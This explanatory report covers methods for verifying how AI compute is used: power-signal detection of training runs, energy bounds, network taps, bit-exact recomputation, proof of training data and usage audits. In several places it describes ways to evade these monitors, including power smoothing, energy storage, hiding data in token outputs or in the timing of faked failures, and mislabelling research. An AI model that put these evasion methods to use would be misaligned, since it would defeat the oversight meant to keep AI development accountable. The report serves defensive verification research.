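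The windows are not independent, because a run's cadence and background stay much the same all day. With an irregular schedule, the tracker detects runs easily at some cadences and hardly at all at others, and the 27% is an average over both. In 15 of 200 simulated runs, it flagged at most 2% of the windows, close to the 1% expected from innocent work.

To reach a decision about a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues turn each window's score into a multiplier:

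Multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. A score that only 1% of innocent windows reach gives a multiplier of 5, and an unremarkable score gives a multiplier below 1. The monitor multiplies these together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, as it would after five consecutive windows with a multiplier of 5.

When runs used the strategy that hid 73% of windows, this test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would probably never have caught 25 of the remaining runs. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the more expensive strategy.

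The 87% is an average over simulated runs with randomly chosen cadences. An operator that chose its cadence might hide a run better, although the model and hardware would limit the choice. But Mishra and colleagues report that the electrical behaviour of real training loads can change completely every few days, and each change could make a hidden run easier to detect.

The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. At that rate, a monitor running it daily at 100 sites would get about 55 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate individually. In theory, the false-alarm rate stays below 0.1% however long a single test runs. But innocent windows tend to shrink the product, typically to around 10⁻²⁴ after one innocent day, and a training run that began later would take a long time to raise it again. In practice, the monitor would have to restart the test regularly and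 accept more false alarms.

### Other loads with a similar rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than training to find out which ones look like it. These included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a chip's own power controller. They used three classifiers that considered more features of the signal than the tracker does, but all three labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Running a model through a large set of test questions could also produce a regular cycle, as could a group of servers that handles only prefill.

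The researchers suggest keeping a list at each facility of lines known not to come from training, as gravitational-wave observatories do for lines from their instruments. They acknowledge that an operator who knew the list could move its training to a listed frequency. A monitor could also list a line from training by mistake. The power controller on one A100 produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, and a monitor that ignored this range everywhere would discard the 0.4 Hz line from Dominion's training site.

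Controller lines should matter less at large sites. Controllers on separate chips do not act in step, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronous training grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the controller line would be 100 times weaker relative to training than it is on one chip. Lines unrelated to training may also come from the building or the grid. At a data centre not used for AI training, Mishra and colleagues found lines in the voltage at intervals of 1 Hz, caused by repeated brief sags. A power meter might not show the same lines, but a monitor would need to check.

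### How much hidden work energy readings allow

Even a monitor that correctly detects a training run does not know how much compute the run has used, which it would need to know if an agreement banned only large runs. Every operation uses energy, so the monitor could try to estimate compute from energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work a monitor could miss when comparing a chip's energy use with the operator's declaration. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that all the declared work took place.

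The difficulty is that operations vary in how much energy they use. On an A100, the number format made a difference of up to 13.5 times. The values being multiplied made a difference of 1.9 times, since multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. Even when the monitor had confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the declared work was at the cheap end of this range, hidden work could use the difference without making the total look suspicious:

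Hidden work allowed = (declared work × spread in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead is the energy the chip uses even when it is not calculating. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the amount of hidden work is limited by the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

The researchers expressed the result in "machines", where one machine is all the 16-bit work the chip could do in the period at its peak speed. If the declared work takes up 42% of that capacity, the spread in energy per operation allows 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 machines of hidden work, where 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden 8-bit operation could use. Uncertainty about overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16 machines. The remaining 58% of the time is also enough for 1.16 machines of 8-bit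 work, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. This is the worst case for the monitor. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as the researchers think training a frontier model probably would, the bound would fall to 0.66.

These bounds may be too generous to a cheating operator, because they assume that every quantity takes its most favourable value at once. The researchers therefore ran a real schedule with hidden work and compared its total energy with an honest run's. They hid 0.41 machines' worth of work without exceeding the energy the monitor would have accepted. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines, which makes energy a very weak check by itself.

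Further checks and assumptions reduce the bound. Each row in the table also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the monitor knows or assumes | Most hidden work, in machines |
|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
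| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never at its lowest | 0.059 |

The bound falls from about 1 to 0.34 only if the monitor knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so its energy use. No monitor can yet check clock speed reliably. The fall to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to hide, and a monitor cannot confirm that assumption with a power meter.

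Even the lowest bound, 0.059 machines, would allow a large violation. If the same proportion held for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of the cluster's capacity over 90 days would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s one at a time and have no formula for a whole facility. They also used the chips' own energy counters. A facility meter would include cooling and losses in the power equipment, which would add to the uncertainty.

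### Power smoothing

Utilities want to remove the rhythm that the tracker looks for, because repeated swings in power demand can make lights flicker and, at certain frequencies, damage the shafts of power-station turbines. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another American utility, limits the swing at a customer's connection to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the main component of the swing from 100,000 H100s at 24.9 MW. If Southern Company measures the swing in the same way, such a cluster would have to reduce it by about 60% to meet the limit.

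Partial smoothing of this kind would probably not defeat the tracker. In the simulations, removing half the swing near the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more at the worst frequencies lowered it to between 45% and 63%.

Operators can smooth the load in several ways. Choukse and colleagues wrote software that gives the chips extra calculations during pauses. It slowed training by less than 5% but wasted energy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program on a large training cluster. Nvidia's GB200 hardware has built-in controls that limit how fast power can change and set a minimum power level.

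Energy storage poses a greater problem for the monitor. A large enough store could supply power during calculation and recharge during each exchange, so that a meter outside the building recorded a flat load, without slowing training. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype that stores energy in the server rack and needs no changes to the training software. The equipment costs money, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that frequent charging wears out batteries, but an operator might buy it anyway to satisfy its electricity utility.

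Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. They propose placing a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself. To flatten the load, the store would have to charge and discharge at the training cadence, which the meter could record. This would work well if one store served a whole building. If every rack had its own store, the monitor would need a meter in every rack and would lose much of the advantage of measuring power from outside. An agreement would therefore have to specify where the meters go before operators install smoothing equipment. Finding such equipment would not be evidence of cheating, since honest operators will have it too.

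### How far the simulations apply to real sites

The tracker is designed for synchronous training. In asynchronous training, chips do not all wait for one another, which removes much of the common rhythm but can make the model less accurate or slower to learn, according to Choukse and colleagues. The three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of simulated asynchronous runs. Those runs still had an unsteady rhythm, so the test does not show whether the classifiers would detect runs with no common rhythm.

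Real cadences also vary more than the simulated ones. The large runs in the simulation had average cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Dominion's 0.4 Hz is below that range, though the tracker does search that frequency. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives iteration times of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. The slower part of this range lies below the tracker's limit of 0.3 Hz, but a monitor could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The shape of the cycle varies too. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes brief dips, bursts and long square pulses, sometimes with faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz on top.

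The simulation of inference is the weakest part of the evidence. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and say that it broadly matches the experience of data-centre engineers, but they did not model inference. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, which should make the test harder, but real inference could contain regular cycles that the model lacks, and these would directly affect the false-alarm rates.

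Researchers cannot measure false alarms from Dominion's recordings alone, because they come from a site that was known to be training. They would need similar recordings from large inference sites, with reliable records of what the chips were doing. Few such data are public. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents about the electrical behaviour of data centres and other large computing loads, mainly to find out how well models predict how these loads respond to grid faults. They found no model of a specific data centre that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to.

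## Network taps and repeated computation as proof of what a cluster ran

Power readings can show that a cluster is behaving unusually, but not which model it was running or on what data. To find that out, a monitor can have a sample of the declared work rerun. The same model should produce the same output given the same input and conditions, so a different output suggests that the operator's account is false or incomplete.

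### Fixing the record and checking pieces of it

The operator first stores the data, such as prompts, outputs and model weights, and gives the monitor only a hash of each piece. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, so the monitor learns nothing about the contents. But the operator can't later pass off altered data as the original, because it would produce a different hash.

Weeks or months later, the monitor picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the corresponding data into a secure computer, which checks whether the data produce the same hashes. The computer then repeats the declared work and compares the result with the recorded output. It reports whether each piece of work passed and, ideally, nothing else.

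Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats missing data, or data that do not match their hash, as an outright failure by the operator. If the data match but the repeated work gives a different output, the operator may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, but does not say what the procedure should be. This is a significant gap, because random checks will deter very little if inspectors get used to dismissing mismatches as faults.

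### How many pieces to repeat

The sampling formula for records and chips, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, also applies here. If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%.

A large violation is easier to find. In the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 3.2% of the work done in 90 days. If the work were divided into pieces of equal chip time, checking 93 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing the false records that hid the run.

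These figures assume that a false piece always fails the comparison. If the comparison were so loose that half of the false pieces passed, 300 checks would expose a 1% fraud only 78% of the time.

The amount of computation the monitor has to repeat depends on the size of each piece. For inference, a piece can be a single pass through the model, which occupies a few chips very briefly. Training is harder to divide, because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The monitor has to start from a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can compare its result only with the next checkpoint. If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, each piece would be an hour's work for the whole cluster, and repeating 93 of them would take 4.3% of the computation used in a 90-day run. Much of the early research therefore looked for ways to check training with less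 computation.

### From weight snapshots to proof of training data

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, each chip's firmware would interrupt its work at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a hash of the model weights then in its memory. The developer would also keep a "training transcript" of every run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the transcript of the run that produced it. Shavit thought it plausible that an operator could not find a second, innocent transcript leading to the same weights, because a model has so many weights.

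Inspectors would need to find only one incriminating chip per run. Shavit considered a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This detection rate applied only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

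The proposal depended on firmware in chips that the operator holds. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security, and relied on inspectors to notice the damage. The firmware also could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

To check the transcripts, Shavit drew on "proof of learning", a method Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for developers to prove they had trained a model. The developer hands over the model's checkpoints, and the checker repeats the training from some of them to see whether each repeat ends close to the next checkpoint. The method was supposed to catch any forger who had done less computing than the original run required. Other researchers soon weakened that guarantee by showing that a forger could choose the starting weights or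 the training data so that a false training history led to the right model.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) responded to these attacks and set a harder goal, which it called "proof of training data". The proof had to work even against a developer who had trained the model and wanted to hide what data it had used. To prevent forged histories, the paper proposed requiring the developer to commit to the random starting point and the order of the data before training began.

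They also found a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measured it as:

Memorisation = average error on text outside the training data − error on this text

In a genuine transcript, the model's memorisation of a piece of text jumps at the first checkpoint after it trained on that text. The researchers saw this in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion weights. A checker can look for the jump at every checkpoint using a small sample of the data, and repeat the training only for suspicious checkpoints, since repetition takes more compute. The tests could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run, and they caught every practical attack published at the time.

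Choi and colleagues nevertheless call their methods "not provably robust". The tests would probably miss a small number of changed examples, and the checker has to see the developer's data and weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol only works if the developer knows all the data before training starts. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning is now a major part of how companies train their best models.

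More recent proposals keep the hashes, the random choice and the repetition, but many would record the evidence outside the chip, on the network cables. They also tend to start with inference, which is easier to repeat.

### Why an honest repetition may not match

Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Running a language model involves billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together).

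Choi and colleagues treated this variation as unavoidable noise, at least in training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of it disappears in inference if the conditions stay the same. Two common inference programs gave results that matched to the last bit, even on different A100s rented from different cloud companies. The exceptions were certain compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. For one of them, switching to other standard software solved the problem.

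The operator would therefore have to record its chip type, software versions, exact weights and how it divided the model among chips. These rarely change during operation. Batch size changes more often, but recording it adds only one whole number per pass through the model.

Exact repetition normally requires the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests in which outputs from two H100 machines always matched, while those from an A100 and an H100 never did. A monitor might therefore need a stock of every type of chip that operators use. To avoid this, Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of the GPU. Its results matched those of several types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. Most tests covered separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, but Cankaya also checked a complete pass. The program is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet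 made it fast.

Without an exact match, the monitor has to tolerate small differences, which a cheating operator could exploit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that with a common 16-bit number format, the differences between honest runs were too large for the check to guarantee much. A 32-bit format made them 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. But 32-bit arithmetic is much slower on AI chips, so operators would resist using it. Recording the conditions looks like the better solution for inference. Cankaya did not test training, where thousands of chips also have to combine their results over a network.

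Rounding differences can even help the monitor. If an operator secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the larger batch could change the rounding and reveal them. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the result when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers, including DeepSeek, have also written software that gives the same result at any batch size, which makes honest work easier to repeat but removes this clue.

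### A network tap that neither side has to trust

Repeating the declared work does not show that the operator declared everything. Cankaya and colleagues address this with a design for a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. All traffic through it has to correspond to declared work, so an operator would need to explain any traffic from a hidden project.

The device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It rewrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. It also hashes the contents (the prompts and answers) and sends the monitor only the hashes. The operator stores the contents in case the monitor asks for them.

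The operator may reasonably fear that the monitor's device will leak business secrets, and the monitor may reasonably fear that the operator has tampered with it. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The design avoids the problem by using optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that divide light in two. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the monitor. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own data and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. To generate the random numbers in the headers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

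A monitor could still recover secret text from hashes if each hash covers too little of it. Many chatbots send their answers one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the message was predictable, the monitor could hash every possible token and read the answer. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

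The speed and storage figures are estimates that assume 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in its own 200-byte message. The data centre would then send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. Over a year, the monitor would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator 1,260 petabytes of messages. Hard drives for the messages would cost about €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packing the messages more efficiently could cut the storage by a factor of 100 or more.

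They tested only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The data centre in their example would need more than 8,000 times as much. This gap is less worrying because other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and commercial taps already run at up to 400. Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 such devices to record trading traffic. However, nobody has shown that the combined system works or that it can withstand a determined attack.

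The equipment should be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the materials for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times what the models' answers alone would generate. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a site of similar size, cost $9.3 billion.

### Hidden work that stays inside

A tap at the edge of the building makes it hard to get a forbidden model out, but it does not stop an operator from training one. The operator could still use the model on site and send out only short results, and even very short results can be valuable.

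An operator could leak small amounts of information by faking hardware failures and encoding a message in their timing. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day, and faking that many would carry about as much information as a text message. Hiding information in the model's answers is a far greater problem. They estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token if the monitor tolerates small numerical differences. At full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the computation exactly would prevent most of this leakage, so the tap's effectiveness depends heavily on progress in eliminating rounding differences.

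The device also does not address hidden messages in prompts coming into the data centre, or information that leaves by radio, through power lines or on a drive that someone carries out. Guards and other sensors would have to deal with those.

To detect the hidden work itself, a monitor could place more taps inside the building. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would add 0.3–0.5% to the cost of the data centre, and taps on the optical links between chips 0.2–1.5%. The links between chips carry so much data that the monitor could record only random samples. Links inside a rack are often copper, which is much harder to tap than fibre, and racks are growing. More than 9,000 of Google's AI chips can work together as one unit, so a tap between units could miss an entire frontier training run.

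The monitor could also fill a machine's memory with random data, then ask for parts of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that answers correctly and quickly has no room left for a hidden model. For a group of servers, the test would take tens of minutes, or hours if it included their solid-state drives. It shows only that the memory is clean at that moment, so the monitor would have to repeat it. The monitor could also use compute accounting, which is close to an audit of the operator's workload logs, to see how much chip time the confirmed work leaves free.

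### Checking secret work without revealing it

The checking computer needs access to the operator's most valuable secrets, including model weights and customers' messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three ways to protect them. The operator can repeat the work inside an enclosure that the monitor controls, the monitor can repeat it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof.

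Cankaya's main plan is a guarded room in the operator's own data centre, connected to the outside only by a few controlled cables. It would contain at least three small clusters: one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party. All the clusters would repeat the same work, and a result could leave the room only if they all produced it. A fast GPU that nobody trusts could do the heavy calculation while a much simpler computer compared the answers. The GPU would not receive the operator's declared answer, so it could not copy it. The room would still be a tempting target for spies, and even a few leaked bits could matter, so Cankaya wants stricter protection for it than for the rest of the building.

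On-chip attestation would avoid the need for such a room. The chip signs a statement about the code it is running, using the same kind of secret key as the delay test. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips offer a version of this, mainly so that cloud customers can keep their data secret from the company that owns the machines. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Both sides would also have to trust the chipmaker, its suppliers and its protection of the keys, which would be hard for China if the chipmaker is American. Chips could also include counters that record how much arithmetic they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that one such design would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100.

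A secure enclosure adds protection around the chip. Some enclosures only reveal tampering, while a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, destroys the chip if someone tries to open the enclosure. A second processor inside monitors the chip and can, for example, compare its memory with the declared work. This processor would sit between the chip and everything else, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. Both sides would have to trust the processor and the company that built the enclosure.

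A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, but producing the proof takes a huge amount of computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At 40% of its peak speed, the chip could do the original pass in less than half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Random sampling makes this more practical, since 300 such proofs would take one A100 less than three days, but frontier models are much larger. Current proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which gives slightly different outputs from a GPU's, and nobody has yet reproduced the GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

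| Method | Cost | Secrecy | Whom both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in a guarded room | A few server racks, plus guards | Secrets stay on site, but the monitor's computer handles them | Only their own computers, plus simple optical parts they can inspect |
| On-chip attestation | Low if the chip already supports it | Secrets stay on the chip | The chipmaker and its suppliers |
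| Secure enclosure | A casing and an extra processor; slowdown unknown | Secrets stay in the enclosure | The makers of the enclosure and processor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nearly 2,000 times the original work in one test | Usually reveals the model's design but not its weights | Neither side's hardware, only the mathematics and software |

A proof or signed statement about one piece of work doesn't show whether the operator left other work out. Any of these methods would therefore still need taps, or monitoring of every chip, to make sure the record is complete.

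### Readiness in late 2026

None of these methods is ready to verify a treaty between rivals. Only attestation is commercially available, in a form that Nvidia did not design for this purpose. Built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). The paper also rates proof of training among the least mature methods.

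Enclosures seem to be behind schedule. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this kind of design among those without working prototypes.

Taps and repeated computation could be ready sooner than methods that require new AI chips, because they use existing parts. Cankaya aims for a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months of an agreement. But the builders' accounts show that development is at an early stage. Cankaya calls the overall design a working draft and says that nobody has yet built the header-cleaning device in the simple, fixed circuitry that a treaty would probably require. The engineering company Amodo Design is still investigating whether optical splitters work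 at the speeds of the links inside a data centre, and has begun early experiments with wiping memory.

The field is small but growing. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that an early meeting on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, which covered confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues are now encouraging others to build a first demonstration of their tap. They think the demonstration would need only one AI server, one tap and one checking server, and would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

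## Usage records, audits and legal reporting duties

Companies that run AI chips already record who uses the chips and for how long, because they need this information to schedule work and bill customers. Auditors could start checking these records now, while engineers are still developing network taps and secure rooms for rerunning computations. However, the company under audit writes most of the records itself.

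### What the records show

Billing records list the customer, the dates and the number of chip-hours charged. An invoice between two companies is fairly hard to falsify, since the customer has its own copy and a bank has handled the payment. But it does not show what the chips computed, and a developer that owns its chips may have no such invoices.

Allocation logs record which machines the scheduling software assigned to each job. They would show, for example, that one customer had 16,000 connected chips for two months, which looks much more like a training run than the same number of chip-hours split among small jobs. Workload logs can also identify the program, model and data, but usually only the developer has these logs.

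*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record the hardware each customer requests, how long the customer uses it, network traffic and energy consumption. Some also record how heavily each chip is used. The companies do not collect customers' code, data or training settings, because doing so would violate their customers' privacy. A cloud company can therefore tell an auditor that a job was large, but usually not whether it used forbidden data.

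### Comparing records with chips and electricity

If inspectors have counted the chips, an auditor can check whether the logs account for all of the chips' time. The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its log entries for that period, including idle time, add up to only 200 million, the missing 16 million would be enough for two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each at 40% utilisation.

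A dishonest operator would fill gaps in its usage records with invented entries, so the auditor also has to compare records that different people keep for different purposes. A customer's job should have left an invoice, a payment and network traffic. An internal job should have an owner who can explain it and code that matches the description. Idle time is easier to invent because an idle chip leaves none of these traces.

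Electricity bills are a weak check on logged idle time. Suppose the log lists 7,000 chips, or 7% of the cluster, as idle when they were training a model. If a busy chip draws 500 watts more than an idle one, the hidden work would add 3.5 MW to a load of about 140 MW, or 2.5%. Normal variation in the energy used per operation could easily explain this increase. Bills are much more useful for detecting an extra hall full of chips than a false log entry.

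### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed plan for auditing these records comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't hiding other compute.

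Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development would need both checks. Even a rule that only required companies to monitor their models would fail if a company could switch off the monitoring on chips the auditor did not know about. The argument is convincing, but it means that the disclosures depend on finding undeclared hardware, which auditors cannot do from a company's internal records.

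A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described how the system could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, recording the GPU-hours, chip type and time for each, along with details that depend on the kind of work.

| Work | User recorded | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
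| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the exchange is used in training |
| Internal use of models | Internal access key | The same details, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work it was monitoring |

The links between jobs would let an auditor trace a training run back to the AI agent that launched it. The database would not contain transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. The auditor would know how much compute these customers used but not what they used it for, so a company could try to disguise its own research as customer work.

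The company would then convert the GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and the ratio it chooses can affect the result. If it did all its research on chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but used a ratio of 2, it would understate its research compute by 20%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which work counts as "capabilities" research. Dean and Larsen include anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and using existing models to help with any of these. They acknowledge many borderline cases, but say the exact boundary is unimportant as long as work outside it cannot do much to improve capabilities. That condition may be hard to meet, since an auditor would have to predict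 what a research project might lead to.

Their example shows how a company's disclosure might look before and after it limited capabilities research.

| Use of compute | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
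| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Both the capabilities research and the customer work used for training count towards the limit, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. The company might publish such a disclosure every two weeks, explaining its methods, listing any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimating the error.

### Sampling and the 6% error

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that are not capabilities research. The company would choose them at random, weighted by compute, so a project that used ten times as much compute would be ten times as likely to appear. This would make large violations easier to catch, and splitting a project into smaller ones would not make it less likely to be sampled.

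If 10% of the compute in this category went to capabilities research, 30 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least some of it. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26% for one disclosure of 30 picks and 84% over six. These figures assume that the picks are random and that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. An auditor would have to control the selection and see the code behind each description, because otherwise a company could choose or describe its projects misleadingly.

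Dean and Larsen do not think this basic system could verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about research on outside compute that is missing from the database, and about capabilities research that a company labels as something else. Both could happen without a plan to deceive, if staff under pressure to meet a target decided unclear cases in their own favor. The company's leaders might also lie, or employees might conceal work from them.

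Dean and Larsen argue that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate, since no company has yet built such a system. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, it would be accurate enough to show that research's share had fallen from 66% to 20%, but much less useful for ruling out a single forbidden training run. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% would be about 102,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the example cluster and enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

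In a version posted a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The estimate depends on a forecast of AI progress as well as the auditing.

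Outside criticism has focused more on the cap than on the audits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than make them reallocate compute. In reply, elifland and romeo judged the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). Lifland had already argued that a delay on internal use would need the same audits, because an auditor would have to make sure no unmonitored chips were running the restricted model.

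Another objection is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, considers a model's prediction error after its initial training a "far better metric" of its capabilities than total training compute. Kaplan also warns that a company could easily manipulate this error, and that later training can make a model much more capable while hardly changing the error. An accurate compute record would still show how much effort a company was putting into research, though not how much progress it had made.

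### Audits of cloud companies and their customers

A cloud company's records can be more trustworthy than a developer's, because the cloud company usually has less to gain from hiding the developer's work. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much compute each customer receives. The cloud company would collect its allocation logs and bills, use the standard formula to estimate each customer's FLOP, and check that all customers' chip-hours add up to the total it billed. It would report the results twice a year to BIS, the American export control agency, or to an accredited auditor.

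If the cloud company cannot measure utilisation, it can estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. Ten million H100-hours at 40% utilisation is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but real utilisation varies so much that a customer billed for those hours may or may not have passed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports every six months would also arrive too late to stop many training runs, since a large run normally takes two to four months.

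The auditor needs to know who each customer really is, because a developer could rent chips through several companies. Exporters now mostly collect basic documents to check that a buyer is not a front for a restricted company. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, for high-risk sales, exporters also identify the buyer's owners, subsidiaries and executives and check their names against government blacklists. Software can do much of this work, but it may miss a carefully hidden owner if its data are incomplete. Independent auditors could then confirm that sellers had done the checks and had not deliberately avoided learning who their customers were.

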